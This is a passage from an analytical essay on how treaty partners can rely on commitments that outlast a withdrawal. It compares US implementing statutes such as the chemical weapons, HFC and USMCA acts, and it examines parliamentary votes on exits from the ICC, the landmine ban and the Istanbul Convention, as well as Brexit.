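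A treaty partner benefits if some of the promised conduct continues after exit. The implementing statute may also make exit less attractive, because the president would release other countries from their obligations while domestic companies remained bound by theirs.

Occasionally an implementing law prevents the executive from withdrawing from a treaty on its own. In January 2017 the UK Supreme Court ruled that ministers needed Parliament's approval to give notice of leaving the European Union, because leaving would remove rights that Parliament had created by statute. American courts have never blocked a treaty exit on this ground.

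### Prohibitions and licences

The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, and about 18 months later Congress passed the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* to carry it out. Under the act, anyone who knowingly makes, possesses or uses a chemical weapon can go to prison for any number of years, or face life imprisonment or death if someone dies as a result. The ban covers anyone in the United States and Americans abroad. It does not depend on the convention being in force, and the act contains its own definition of a chemical weapon, so courts could keep applying the ban after the United States left the convention.

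The act also restricts the government. Federal agencies and soldiers may keep old chemical weapons until they destroy them, but this exemption does not cover making new ones. A president who left the convention to rebuild an arsenal would therefore be asking officials to commit a crime, although the president's own Justice Department would decide whether to prosecute them.

A licensing system suits treaties that reduce an activity gradually. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) cool refrigerators and air conditioners, but they are also powerful greenhouse gases. Countries agreed to phase them down in the 2016 Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. The American Innovation and Manufacturing Act (codified as *American innovation and manufacturing*, 2020) forbids companies to produce or import HFCs without allowances from the Environmental Protection Agency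 (EPA). The agency must keep the national total below a falling share of a baseline: 90 percent through 2023, 60 percent from 2024, 30 percent from 2029, 20 percent from 2034 and 15 percent from 2036.

Congress passed this law in December 2020, almost two years before the Senate approved the Kigali Amendment by 69 votes to 27. Congress copied the treaty's obligation into a law that does not depend on the treaty. The law mentions neither the amendment nor the Montreal Protocol, but its baseline formula matches Kigali's formula for HFC consumption. The law takes average HFC use in 2011–2013 and adds 15 percent of the country's 1989 level of HCFCs and 0.42 percent of its 1989 level of CFCs, two older families of refrigerant. Kigali adds 15 percent of a country's HCFC baseline, which includes 2.8 percent of its 1989 CFCs, and 15 percent of 2.8 percent is 0.42 percent.

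The EPA can speed up this schedule in response to a petition, but the law does not let the agency slow it down. Congress left other decisions to the EPA, such as whether to restrict HFCs in particular products. In 2025 the EPA proposed relaxing some of the product restrictions it had adopted, including those on supermarket refrigeration. A treaty partner should therefore trust the limits Congress wrote into the statute more than the rules it allowed an agency to make.

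### Inspections and lawsuits

The chemical weapons act protects inspections much less well than it protects the ban. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the convention, visit chemical plants to check what companies have declared. If a plant's owner refuses entry, the American government needs a warrant, and for a routine inspection it must submit an affidavit showing that the convention "is in force for the United States". After an exit, no official could truthfully sign one, so any owner could keep the inspectors out. The duty to report would lose its purpose too, because the act asks companies for the information that the inspectors need.

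Even while the United States is a party, the act lets the president refuse any inspection that may threaten national security, a right the convention does not give. The act also forbids inspectors to send samples to laboratories outside the United States. A partner that read only the treaty would overestimate what American law allows inspectors to do.

Private lawsuits can help when a government does not want to enforce its own law. The HFC statute adopts the Clean Air Act provision that lets citizens sue companies that break the rules, or the EPA if it neglects a mandatory duty. An environmental group or a company that had invested in substitutes could use this provision to defend the phase-down if it could show that the violation harmed it. A foreign government probably could not, since the Clean Air Act's definition of a person does not list foreign governments.

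Congress took the opposite approach with the USMCA, the trade agreement with Mexico and Canada that replaced the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) in 2020. The *United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement Implementation Act* (2020) allows only the United States to bring a claim under the agreement or to challenge a government action in an American court for being inconsistent with it. The chemical weapons act does allow private claims, but they protect companies from the inspectors. For example, a company can sue the United States if an inspection exposes its trade secrets.

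### Clauses that end the law with the treaty

The president could end almost all of the USMCA's implementing law without asking Congress to repeal it. Under a clause in the US Code's *Termination of USMCA* (2020), the implementing act ceases to have effect on the day the agreement is no longer in force for the United States. Only that clause and the part of the act that appropriated money would survive. The provisions that would lapse include those for a committee and a hotline to monitor workers' rights, and for labour attachés in Mexico.

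When President Trump threatened to leave NAFTA in his first term, lawyers argued about how much of its implementing act would survive. Congress settled that question for the USMCA by making its implementing act lapse if the United States leaves the agreement. Helfer calls this a "self-destruct" clause and notes that the law for the trade agreement with South Korea has one too. Leaving the USMCA takes six months' notice, and if a president can validly give that notice alone, the act provides no protection.

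The clause can also take effect without a withdrawal. On 1 July 2026 the Trump administration declined to extend the USMCA, so the agreement will expire in 2036 unless the three countries agree to extend it, as CBS News reported in *U.S. says it won't extend key trade deal with Canada and Mexico* (2026). The administration had not given notice of withdrawal, according to the National Law Review's *USMCA Joint Review Triggers Annual Reviews*. If the agreement expires, the implementing act will lapse with it.

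Congress had a good reason to write the clause. The act gives Mexican and Canadian goods low tariffs because those countries do the same for American goods. If the act survived an exit, American tariffs would stay low while Mexico and Canada were free to raise theirs. A statute that outlasts a treaty is easier to justify when the country would want to limit the activity even if no other country did, but in those cases its treaty partners also have the least reason to worry about exit. Limits on weapons or AI development may be closer to the trade case if legislators fear falling behind a rival that is no longer under any obligation.

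A statute that doesn't expire with its treaty could still face a constitutional challenge after an exit. Congress can legislate only on certain subjects, but *Missouri v. Holland* (1920) allowed it to implement a treaty through a law it might otherwise have had no power to pass. If the treaty ended, that justification might end too. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court avoided ruling on the scope of this treaty-based power by reading the chemical weapons act too narrowly to cover a woman prosecuted for trying to poison her husband's lover. Congress can defend limits on commercial production, such as those on HFCs, under its power over interstate commerce, which doesn't depend on a treaty.

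| | Chemical weapons act | HFC law | USMCA act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main content | Criminal ban | Falling limit on production and consumption | Tariff and customs rules, labour and environmental monitoring |
| Effect of exit on the text | The ban stays, but routine inspection warrants become unavailable | None | Almost the whole act lapses |
| Who can sue apart from the government | Companies that inspections have harmed | Citizens, against violators or the EPA | Nobody, for breaches of the agreement |

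No American exit has yet tested any of these three laws, so the table shows what should happen according to their wording. A president determined to leave one of the agreements might also try to change the law that implements it.

### Regulation as a weaker base

The Obama administration joined the Paris Agreement as an executive agreement, and Congress never passed a statute requiring the country to meet its emissions target. The government relied largely on regulations that agencies issued under existing laws. For cars and trucks, these regulations rested on the EPA's 2009 endangerment finding that six greenhouse gases, including HFCs, endanger public health and welfare. Once the EPA makes such a finding, the Clean Air Act requires it to set emission standards for new vehicles.

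The endangerment finding survived the first American exit from the Paris Agreement, in 2020, but not the second. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump ordered a review of the finding. The EPA proposed repealing it that July and issued the final repeal on 12 February 2026, two weeks after the second exit took effect, along with a repeal of the greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. The agency argued that the Clean Air Act does not authorise it to regulate vehicles in response to global climate change. Health and environmental groups challenged the repeal in the federal appeals court in Washington.

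The repeal took almost 13 months and needed no vote in Congress, but the EPA had to publish a proposal, consider public comments and give reasons that a court could review. That is slower than the six months' notice that would end both the USMCA and its implementing act. A regulation is easier to undo than an ordinary statute, but it may give partners more warning than a statute that ends automatically with the treaty.

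The history of HFC policy suggests that a statute can survive when a regulation does not. In 2015 the EPA tried to restrict HFCs under an older part of the Clean Air Act, but two years later a federal appeals court ruled that the agency could not use that provision to make manufacturers replace them. The 2020 statute gave the agency clear authority. It was still in the US Code in July 2026, five months after the administration repealed the endangerment finding, a regulation that covered some of the same greenhouse gases. But chemical companies that sold substitutes for HFCs had supported the statute, and their support might be the main reason it survived.

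Regulations are also likely to fail when a partner needs them most, because a president who dislikes a treaty enough to leave it will probably dislike the regulations that carry it out. Zelinsky (2026), in *The Cost of US Withdrawal From 66 International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties*, similarly warned that losing both the endangerment finding and membership of the UN climate convention could weaken US domestic and international climate mechanisms together, perhaps in ways that later governments would struggle to reverse. A president can also stop carrying out a treaty without leaving it. The Congressional Research Service discussed this option in 2017 as an alternative to withdrawing from the Paris Agreement.

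### Repeal and defunding

Congress can repeal an implementing law by simple majorities in both houses if the president signs the repeal. Opponents in the Senate can usually demand 60 votes out of 100, but a majority of senators can change that rule. A statute is therefore safest when a party other than the president's controls at least one house, which is also the condition that makes a veto over exit effective.

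Canada's experience with the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 agreement to cut greenhouse gases, shows that a statute may achieve little when the government opposes it. The Conservative government elected in 2006 lacked a majority, and in 2007 the opposition parties passed the Kyoto Protocol Implementation Act against its wishes. The act required the government to publish plans for meeting Canada's target. The plan it published admitted that Canada would miss the target, and a federal court ruled in 2008 that judges could not enforce the duty. After winning a majority in May 2011, the Conservatives gave notice of withdrawal from the treaty that December and repealed the act in June 2012, before the withdrawal took effect.

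Defunding a law is easier than repealing it because its supporters must repeatedly win funding for it. A majority in one house may be unable to repeal the law, but it can refuse to pass a budget that pays for it. For example, the HFC statute authorised $5 million a year for three years to help small businesses buy recycling equipment, but the grants depended on Congress later appropriating the money.

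A larger example is the planned nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Federal law names it as the site for permanent storage and requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide whether to license it. Congress stopped funding the project in 2011 without repealing the law. Two years later a court ordered the commission to resume work with the roughly $11 million it still had. The court could not make Congress provide more, and the commission has never reached a decision.

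An inspection agency could lose its funding in the same way. Congress could reduce the risk by letting the agency charge fees to the companies it licenses and spend the money without an annual vote. But a prohibition enforced by ordinary courts and prosecutors needs no separate budget, which is another reason to expect the ban on chemical weapons to last longer than the inspections.

### Refusing to enforce the law

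A president can also leave a statute unchanged and decline to enforce it. The clearest recent case is the law on TikTok. It has nothing to do with a treaty, but it had unusually strong support. The House of Representatives first passed a version by 352 votes to 65, and the Senate approved the final law by 79 to 18 in April 2024, in a foreign aid package. The law gave TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, until 19 January 2025 to sell its American business. After that date, app stores and hosting companies that kept serving TikTok could owe up to $5,000 for each American user. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law two days before the deadline.

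ByteDance did not sell, and on 20 January, his first day in office, Trump ordered the attorney general not to enforce the law for 75 days. He repeatedly renewed the order, although the law allowed only one extension of up to 90 days, and only if the president could show Congress binding agreements for a sale. Attorney General Pam Bondi also wrote to technology companies that they had broken no law and that the Justice Department was giving up any claims against them.

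Congress had authorised only the attorney general to enforce the law, so competitors and users could not sue the app stores. Challenging the attorney general's inaction would also have been difficult, because American courts have presumed since *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that they should not review an agency's decision not to enforce a law.

The statute did influence some of the companies. Apple and Google kept TikTok out of their stores until 13 February 2025, more than three weeks after Trump's order, presumably because a later attorney general could have sued them for violations during this period. The dispute ended on 22 January 2026, when a new joint venture took over TikTok's American business. Its main investors are Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX. ByteDance kept 19.9 percent, just below the 20 percent at which the law treats an app as foreign-controlled.

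ByteDance gave up control about a year late, on terms the president had approved. Some members of Congress questioned whether its continued licensing of the app's recommendation algorithm complied with the law. If the statute had implemented a treaty, the other party would have waited about a year for the promised conduct and then received a version the president had negotiated.

The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act forbids American companies from bribing foreign officials, and Congress amended it in 1998 to implement an international convention against bribery. In February 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to stop opening new cases under the act for 180 days, with some exceptions. The department resumed enforcement that June with narrower priorities. The United States remained a party to the convention throughout, so neither a veto over exit nor a permanent statute would have prevented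 the pause.

The HFC law is better protected, since citizens can sue when the EPA neglects a mandatory duty, but lawsuits take time and a president could use the delay. Other statutes can also give a president lawful ways to undermine an agreement. The Legal 500's *The USMCA After July 1, 2026, Review* (2026), a guide for businesses, warns that American national security tariffs may apply to Canadian goods even if they meet the USMCA's rules. Steel and aluminium are especially exposed to these tariffs.

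### What a partner still loses

A statute that is still enforced after a country leaves a treaty cannot replace the rights the country's partners had under it. Only members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can request a challenge inspection, a short-notice search for a suspected violation, and only on another member's territory. If the United States left, its criminal ban on chemical weapons could remain in force, but other governments could no longer request these inspections to check whether it was obeying the ban.

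The partner also loses its right to complain under the treaty. For example, the USMCA lets panels with members from two of the countries review certain tariff decisions. When a country leaves, the US Code's *Effect of termination of USMCA country status* sends these pending cases to review under ordinary American law. A partner that thinks the American government is neglecting a surviving statute can protest diplomatically, but it no longer has a treaty right to have the statute carried out.

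How much this matters depends on how easily outsiders can observe the conduct. HFCs are commercial products, and companies must tell the EPA at least once a year how much they produce, import and export. Sales and atmospheric measurements give foreign governments some further evidence. A secret chemical weapons programme would leave no such commercial record, so a ban without inspections would reassure a rival much less.

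The earlier three-term example roughly shows the value of a surviving statute to a partner that gives up 2 and gains 1 per term. An agreement that presidents can end alone lasts 1.53 terms on average, which leaves 1.47 terms after an exit. If a surviving statute is certain to be enforced, and the conduct it preserves is worth half as much without inspections, the partner gains another 0.73, for a total of about 2.27, and signs. If the chance that the statute stays in force and is enforced is only 60 percent, the total falls to about 1.97 and the partner refuses. With a self-destruct clause, the total stays at 1.53.

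A statute that survives treaty exit also creates a problem at home. It still limits domestic companies after the other parties' treaty obligations to their government have ended, which gives those companies a stronger case for repeal. The HFC law partly addresses this. From 2033, it bars American companies from exporting HFCs to any country without similar requirements or commitments, which gives other countries a reason to keep their own limits whether or not the United States is still in the treaty. But the EPA decides which countries qualify, and the law gives those countries no equivalent right to judge the United States.

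## Parliamentary consent when the government has a secure majority

A legislative veto over treaty exit has the same weakness as an implementing law, which a majority in the legislature can repeal. A government has a secure majority if it has enough loyal legislators to win a vote on exit without the opposition. Tsebelis's absorption rule implies that the veto then adds no constraint. Recent votes on exit mostly fit that prediction, but South Africa's government, despite its large majority, abandoned an exit after a court ruled that it needed parliament's approval.

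### Ten exits compared

The table covers attempts to leave three treaties and the European Union, plus Russia's decision to revoke its ratification of the nuclear test ban treaty, which has never entered into force. The landmine ban is a 1997 convention against anti-personnel mines, and the five countries that left it in 2025 all border Russia. The Istanbul Convention is a Council of Europe treaty on violence against women. For parliaments with two chambers, the table shows seats and votes in the lower house.

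| Exit | Who had to consent | Government's seats | Votes for and against (votes for as a share of all members) | From announcement to notice | Change of course |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, European Union, 2017 | Both houses | About 330 of 650 | 494–122 (76%) | 6 months | Promise of a later vote on the deal |
| South Africa, International Criminal Court (ICC), 2017 | Both houses | 249 of 400 | No vote | Notice came first | Government revoked its notice |
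| Russia, nuclear test ban, 2023 | Both houses | 324 of 450 | 415–0 (92%) | 1 month | None |
| Latvia, landmine ban, 2025 | One chamber | About 52 of 100 | 66–14 (66%) | 3 months | None |
| Lithuania, landmine ban, 2025 | One chamber | About 86 of 141 | 107–0 (76%) | 3 months | None |
| Estonia, landmine ban, 2025 | One chamber | About 52 of 101 | 81–1 (80%) | 3 months | None |
| Finland, landmine ban, 2025 | One chamber | About 108 of 200 | 157–18 (79%) | 3 months | None |
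| Poland, landmine ban, 2025 | Both houses and the president | About 240 of 460 | 413–15 (90%) | 5 months | None |
| Hungary, ICC, 2025 | One chamber | 135 of 199 | 134–37 (67%) | 2 months | Next government revoked the notice |
| Latvia, Istanbul Convention, 2025 | One chamber, but the president can return the law | About 52 of 100, divided | 56–32 (56%) | No notice by October 2026 | Parliament postponed the decision |

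In eight of the nine votes, the government wanted to exit the treaty, won the vote, and then gave notice. The ninth, on the Istanbul Convention, went against the prime minister and has not led to notice.

### How Hungary left the court and came back

In Hungary the required vote made no visible difference. Under a 2005 law, the Hungarian Parliament has to authorise withdrawal from a convention. Viktor Orbán's cabinet decided to leave the International Criminal Court (ICC) on 3 April 2025, around the time of a visit by the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, who was under an ICC arrest warrant. The decision, published in the official gazette, Magyar Közlöny, as *1090/2025. (IV. 3.) Korm. határozat* (2025), instructed the foreign minister to make the necessary declarations and did not mention parliament. Parliament approved the exit 47 days later by 134 votes to 37, with 7 abstentions,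 according to Telex's *Hungarian Parliament votes in favor of Hungary leaving International Criminal Court* (2025). Orbán's alliance had 135 seats, so it needed no votes from other members.

The government gave notice on 2 June 2025. Withdrawal from the court takes effect a year after notice, and Hungary held an election within that year, in April 2026. Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 141 of the 199 seats, according to Reuters' *Magyar's parliamentary majority in Hungary increases after final count* (2026). On 25 May, Magyar submitted a bill to cancel the exit. Parliament passed it two days later by 133 votes to 37, again largely along party lines, according to AP's *Hungary’s parliament votes to remain a member of the International Criminal Court* (2026). The United Nations' depositary notice, *Hungary* (2026), dates the revocation to 29 May, four days before the withdrawal would have taken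 effect.

Hungary's parliament therefore backed the government both times. The country stayed in the International Criminal Court (ICC) because an election fell within the notice period and Orbán lost it. If he had won, the consent rule would not have kept Hungary in the court. The rule also did not prevent a breach while Hungary was still a member. The government let Netanyahu visit and leave, and the ICC found that it had violated its duty to arrest him.

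### Why votes on exit are often lopsided

A treaty partner could interpret a large majority for leaving in three ways. Legislators may approve whatever the government proposes, in which case the veto does not restrain it. The parties may agree on leaving, in which case the veto may still restrain a leader whose wish to leave is less widely shared. Or governments may propose only the exits they expect legislators to approve, in which case the veto may be preventing other exits that never come to a vote.

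Subtracting the government's seats from the votes for exit gives the minimum number of votes that came from other parties. This is one way to tell whether parliament broadly agreed with an exit or merely approved the government's decision. The number is zero in Hungary, but in the votes to leave the landmine treaty it is 14 in Latvia, 21 in Lithuania, 29 in Estonia, 49 in Finland and about 170 in Poland. Poland's main opposition party, Law and Justice, bitterly opposed Donald Tusk's government and had no reason to help it. Government and opposition parties in these five countries had come to the same view of the Russian threat, and these exits would probably have passed under a minority government too.

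The subtraction is misleading if the opposition is not free to vote no. At least 91 votes for Russia's decision on the test ban came from outside the ruling party, United Russia, but the other parties in the Duma, the lower house, rarely oppose the Kremlin on foreign policy. The Duma finished with the bill 13 days after President Putin raised the idea in public, and the upper house then approved it by 156 votes to none. A unanimous vote does not prove that a legislature is a rubber stamp, since nobody in Lithuania's parliament voted against leaving the landmine ban either. It helps to know whether the same legislators ever defeat the government on other matters.

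Russian law requires a statute to end a treaty that parliament ratified by statute, but in urgent cases the president can suspend the treaty first. Russia suspended the treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe in 2007 and passed the law denouncing it in 2023. By then, its partners had gone without the treaty's inspections and data for more than 15 years. Even in a country with an independent legislature, a consent rule that covers only formal exit lets the executive suspend a treaty before parliament votes.

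How a country joined a treaty may also help explain broad agreement on leaving it. In *The Breakdown of International Treaties*, Nzelibe (2018) argues that treaties which legislatures approve without a struggle are easier to leave, because no interest group fought for them and is ready to defend them. His examples are the ICC and investment treaties, which he contrasts with trade agreements that passed by slim margins and lasted. The landmine ban fits his account, since few people in the five countries stood to lose money or work when the ban ended. But a country that leaves a trade agreement also faces higher tariffs from its partners. Nzelibe mentions this, and it might be a better explanation for why trade agreements last than the struggle to approve them.

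### The exits that governments do not put to a vote

Suppose a country's governments consider leaving ten treaties, expect to lose the vote on four, and propose leaving the other six. The official record would show that the legislature approved all six proposals, but not that the consent requirement had prevented four other exits.

South Africa's government gave notice that it would leave the International Criminal Court (ICC) before it knew that it needed a vote in parliament, so we know that it wanted to leave. The African National Congress (ANC) held 62 percent of the seats in the National Assembly when the High Court ruled in February 2017 that parliament had to approve the exit. The government could have asked for that approval at once, but it revoked the notice in March and introduced a new bill in December to repeal the domestic statute on the ICC. Parliament never passed the bill,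 and the ANC abandoned the plan to leave in December 2022.

The government probably had enough votes to pass the bill to leave the court. But South Africa's constitution obliges parliament to involve the public in its work, so the bill meant hearings at which lawyers and victims' groups could attack it. The ANC also replaced Jacob Zuma with Cyril Ramaphosa as president in February 2018, while the bill was pending. Requiring a vote gave the government time to lose interest, and the change of president may have mattered more than the hearings. Still, without the ruling, South Africa would have left the court by October 2017, before either could have had an effect.

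A government may resist a parliamentary vote that it would win. Theresa May's government fought a case up to the UK Supreme Court to avoid asking Parliament for permission to start Brexit. It lost in January 2017, then won the final Commons vote on the bill granting that permission by 372 votes. Many of the opposition members who voted for the bill had campaigned to stay in the European Union but did not want to defy the 2016 referendum. The government had planned to give notice of withdrawal by the end of March 2017 and did so on 29 March, so the ruling did not delay the notice.

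### When the majority disappears

Britain's later experience is the best evidence that a secure majority matters, because the government's majority changed during the exit. May called an early election for June 2017 and lost her majority. That December, rebels from her own party helped pass an amendment, by 309 votes to 305, under which the withdrawal agreement could not take effect without a new statute. The Commons rejected her deal three times in early 2019, the first time by 432 votes to 202. The exit date slipped from 29 March 2019 to 31 January 2020. Boris Johnson then won an 80-seat majority in December 2019, and Parliament passed his version of the deal within six weeks.

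Parliament mostly fought over the terms of Brexit rather than whether to leave. It never made the government revoke the notice, although the EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2018 that Britain could do so alone, whereas an extension needed the agreement of the other 27 members. Still, the Commons had let the government give notice with almost no concessions, but it delayed departure by ten months when the government could no longer count on its votes.

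### Supermajorities and second chambers

Requiring a two-thirds majority to limit one-party control would have changed few of the results in the table. Hungary's exit got 134 votes, one more than the 133 needed for two thirds of its 199 seats. The rule would have stopped Latvia's exit from the Istanbul Convention. It would also have stopped Latvia's exit from the landmine ban, by one vote, if it had counted all 100 members rather than only those who voted. The ANC would have needed 18 votes from other parties.

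Electoral systems can also turn a modest lead among voters into two thirds of the seats, as Hungary's did in 2026, when Tisza won 53 percent of the vote. *TISZA wins constitutional majority in Hungarian parliamentary elections*, from the Polish foreign policy institute PISM, points out that 133 seats are enough to amend the constitution. Orbán's alliance had that many too. Either government could have abolished a domestic rule that stood in its way, but not shortened the ICC's notice period, because Hungary cannot amend the court's statute on its own.

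A supermajority rule could instead require support from legislators outside the government. For example, exit could need an ordinary majority that includes at least a third of the members who do not belong to a governing party. In Hungary that would have meant 22 of 64 such members, and the exit would almost certainly have failed. At least four of the five landmine exits would have passed. Latvia's is uncertain because it needed 16 votes from outside the coalition and had 14 if every coalition member voted yes, though it probably had more, since 18 members did not vote. The rule would have been useless in Russia, and a governing party elsewhere might try to evade it by sponsoring small parties that are independent only in name.

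The absorption rule applies to second chambers too. Poles elect their Senate on the same day as the lower house, and in 2025 the same coalition controlled both. The British Conservatives had no majority in the House of Lords, which amended the Brexit bill twice, to protect EU citizens in Britain and to guarantee Parliament a vote on the final deal. The Commons removed both amendments on 13 March 2017, and the Lords gave way the same evening. They could have delayed the bill for about a year, but they are unelected, and few wanted to obstruct a referendum result that the Commons had accepted by four votes to one. An elected chamber might have held out longer, though none of these cases includes one that opposed the exit.

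### Coalition partners and presidents

Coalition partners that favour a treaty cannot always protect it. Evika Siliņa's three-party government took office in Latvia in 2023 promising to ratify the Istanbul Convention, which entered into force for the country on 1 May 2024. In September 2025 opposition members proposed leaving it, and one of the governing parties, the Union of Greens and Farmers, joined them. On 30 October the Saeima, Latvia's single-chamber parliament, voted to leave, defying both the prime minister and the president (Reuters, *Latvian parliament votes to quit convention protecting women*, 2025).

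The two governing parties that supported the convention could not block the exit because Latvia's parliament can order one without the government's agreement. If the decision had belonged to the prime minister alone, Latvia would not have voted to leave. Giving a legislature a say over exit makes a treaty commitment more secure only if that say is a veto. If the legislature can also act by itself, treaty partners have to worry that either the legislature or the government could start an exit.

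President Edgars Rinkēvičs returned the law to parliament on 3 November. According to the President of Latvia's *Likumprojektu grozījumi*, he wrote that joining and leaving a convention within one parliamentary term sends Latvia's allies a "contradictory message" about its readiness to fulfil its obligations in good faith. He also objected that parliament had ordered a new law on domestic violence to replace the convention's protections and then voted to leave before the government had drafted it. He asked the Saeima to leave the decision to the next parliament.

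This was a weak legal check. Rinkēvičs could ask parliament to reconsider but could not annul its decision, according to Euronews' *Protesto em massa contra a potencial saída da Letónia* (2025), and the same ordinary majority could have passed the law again. Yet two days later the Saeima voted 53 to 18 to delay the law by accepting proposals on it until 1 November 2026, a month after the next election. BB.lv's *Сейм берет паузу* (2025) lists the National Alliance and the United List among the parties behind the delay, though most of their members had just voted to leave. The Greens and Farmers did not take part.

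The return let these legislators retreat without voting for the convention. They also faced pressure from abroad and at home. More than a dozen European countries had written to them before the first vote, LRT (2025) reported, and over 60,000 people signed an appeal to the president not to sign the law. Latvia's majority for exit was a temporary alliance across the government and the opposition, so it was easier to break up than a disciplined party's secure majority, which might have ignored both the return and the pressure.

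The convention still applied in Latvia nearly a year later. The newly elected Saeima may debate the exit law or leave it off the agenda, according to Daily Baltic's *Next Saeima may shelve convention debate, but referendum needs constitutional change* (2026). Via Baltica's *Latvia* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Andris Kulbergs has suggested a consultative referendum.

A larger majority could have avoided the delay, because Latvia's president cannot return a law that two thirds of the Saeima have declared urgent. Poland's president has a stronger power, a veto that the lower house can override only with three fifths of the votes. If all 460 members vote, that takes 276, and the governing coalition has about 240. But the landmine exit did not test the veto, because the president was an ally of the opposition, which also wanted to leave.

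A president can also use their powers against a treaty. The law that kept Hungary in the International Criminal Court needed the signature of President Tamás Sulyok, whom *Hungary lawmakers vote to stop Orban-initiated ICC exit* describes as an Orbán ally. He signed it before the 2 June deadline. If he had referred it to the Constitutional Court, which can take up to 30 days, the deadline might have passed first.

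### A rule that could survive one-party control

Delay helped keep Hungary, South Africa and Latvia in their treaties, but whether a delay includes an election is partly luck. If a government gives notice at a random point in a four-year term, the chance that an election falls within the notice period is about 12 percent for six months, 25 percent for one year and 50 percent for two. A government can reduce that chance to zero by giving notice soon after it wins an election.

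It is more reliable to require two votes with an election in between, as Sweden does to amend its constitution. Under such a rule, Hungary's parliament could have approved the exit in 2025, but the government could not have given notice until the parliament elected in 2026 agreed. That parliament would have refused. Latvia arrived at something similar by accident when the Saeima set its deadline for proposals.

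Requiring a second vote after an election would also delay a country that has good reason to leave. Finland's next parliamentary election is due in April 2027, so a two-vote rule would have bound it to the landmine ban for almost two more years while Russia was at war with Ukraine. A government in that position might decide to violate the treaty instead. The rule could allow for exits with wide support by waiving the second vote if a third of the members outside the government agree to leave.

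If the rule included that exception and required the government itself to propose the exit, at least four of the five exits from the landmine treaty would have gone ahead at once. Hungary's ICC exit would have had to wait for the election, and the Latvian parliament's vote to leave the Istanbul Convention would have had no effect, because the government opposed leaving. However, it is easy to design a rule that fits ten known cases, and governments subject to this one would choose different moments to act and perhaps different coalition partners.

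A party with enough seats to rewrite the constitution could also repeal a domestic rule that delays treaty exit, and then withdraw. Negotiators can guard against this by putting the delay in the treaty, which one state cannot change alone. In a country that votes at least every four years, a notice period slightly longer than four years would always include an election. This notice period would also slow exits that every party supports, and exceptions for those exits would be harder to write into a treaty than into a domestic rule.

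Cancelling a withdrawal notice should be easier than giving one, whatever the rule for leaving. Magyar's government could pass a law within days because it had 141 seats and a president who signed it. A coalition with a narrow majority might have needed weeks and missed the deadline, even if most Hungarians wanted to stay. A consent rule can avoid this by letting the executive cancel a notice without a parliamentary vote.

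## Cross-party agreement compared with legal barriers to exit

Rules that block or delay exit matter only when a leader wants to leave. A treaty partner might be safer if the parties competing for power supported the treaty, because few leaders would then want to leave.

In the three-term example, each president has a 0.3 chance of wanting to leave, and a legislature that blocks half of those exits raises the partner's expected gain from 1.53 to 2.19. If cross-party agreement instead cuts that chance to 0.1, and presidents can still withdraw without the legislature's consent, the treaty has a 0.9 chance of surviving the first term, 0.81 of surviving two and 0.729 of surviving all three. The partner's expected gain is then 2.44. Without cross-party agreement, the legislature would have to block two thirds of the exits that presidents want to produce the same expected gain.

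However, cross-party agreement is harder to arrange than a veto on exit, because negotiators can ask another government for a legal rule but cannot secure its opposition's support for the treaty in the same way.

### How agreement protected American commitments

The usual example is the United States after the Second World War. In *Dead Center*, Kupchan and Trubowitz (2007) measured how often majorities or near majorities of both parties in Congress voted together. Between Pearl Harbor in 1941 and the Tet Offensive in 1968, they did so on nearly three in four foreign policy votes, compared with about half of domestic ones. Before the war, foreign policy had swung between extremes as the parties alternated in power. Afterwards, presidents of both parties combined military strength with membership of alliances and international institutions. Kupchan and Trubowitz doubt that this strategy would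 have outlasted President Roosevelt and the Republican capture of Congress after the war without this cross-party agreement.

Roosevelt worked for cross-party agreement. The Senate had rejected the League of Nations after President Wilson designed it around the interests of Democratic voters and ignored those of Republican voters. Roosevelt kept the United Nations Charter free of provisions that might provoke Republicans, and he appointed Republicans to important foreign policy posts.

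Kupchan and Trubowitz also credit much of the agreement between the parties to the German, Japanese and Soviet threats, and to economic growth that eased class conflict at home. The same threats gave every president a reason to keep the alliances, so the voting record cannot show how much of the continuity came from that agreement.

### Why hawks find ratification easier

Some presidents can win support from both parties more easily than others. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*, start from the old idea that only a hawk like Richard Nixon could have gone to China. When a president asks for arms reductions, other politicians and voters may not know whether the treaty is safe or the president just likes disarmament. A hawk's support is better evidence that the treaty is safe, because a hawk is less likely than a dove to favor disarmament for its own sake.

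Suppose, for example, that half of all possible arms treaties are safe. A hawk proposes 80 percent of the safe ones and 10 percent of the unsafe ones, while a dove proposes all of the safe ones and 70 percent of the unsafe ones. A treaty the hawk proposes then has an 89 percent chance of being safe (0.40/0.45), compared with 59 percent for one the dove proposes (0.50/0.85).

Kreps and colleagues argue that a dove can close this gap by winning the endorsement of well-informed legislators, but those legislators can ask for something in return. In 2010, President Obama needed Republican votes for New START, a treaty with Russia that limited nuclear weapons, and promised about $85 billion over ten years for the laboratories and factories that maintain American warheads. The Senate approved the treaty 71 to 26. It had approved George W. Bush's 2002 nuclear treaty with Russia 95 to 0. The parties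 had moved further apart by 2010, so the presidents' reputations cannot explain the whole difference.

This suggests to a partner that a treaty signed by a hawk is less likely to be abandoned after the next election, since the party most likely to attack it has already defended it. But this protection can weaken over time. Ronald Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, and a president from his own party withdrew from it three decades later.

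### What polarization weakens

Polarization can make both cross-party agreement and legal barriers less effective at preventing exit. It raises the chance that a president will want to leave, and it makes legislators from the president's party less willing to refuse. Myrick (2026), in *Five Questions on Polarization and International Politics*, an interview about her 2025 book, describes how this happens. Voters come to care more about getting the policy they want than about how leaders enter and leave agreements, and Congress becomes less able to check the president. Presidents who cannot win over the other party then turn to executive agreements and political commitments, which their successors can drop more easily.

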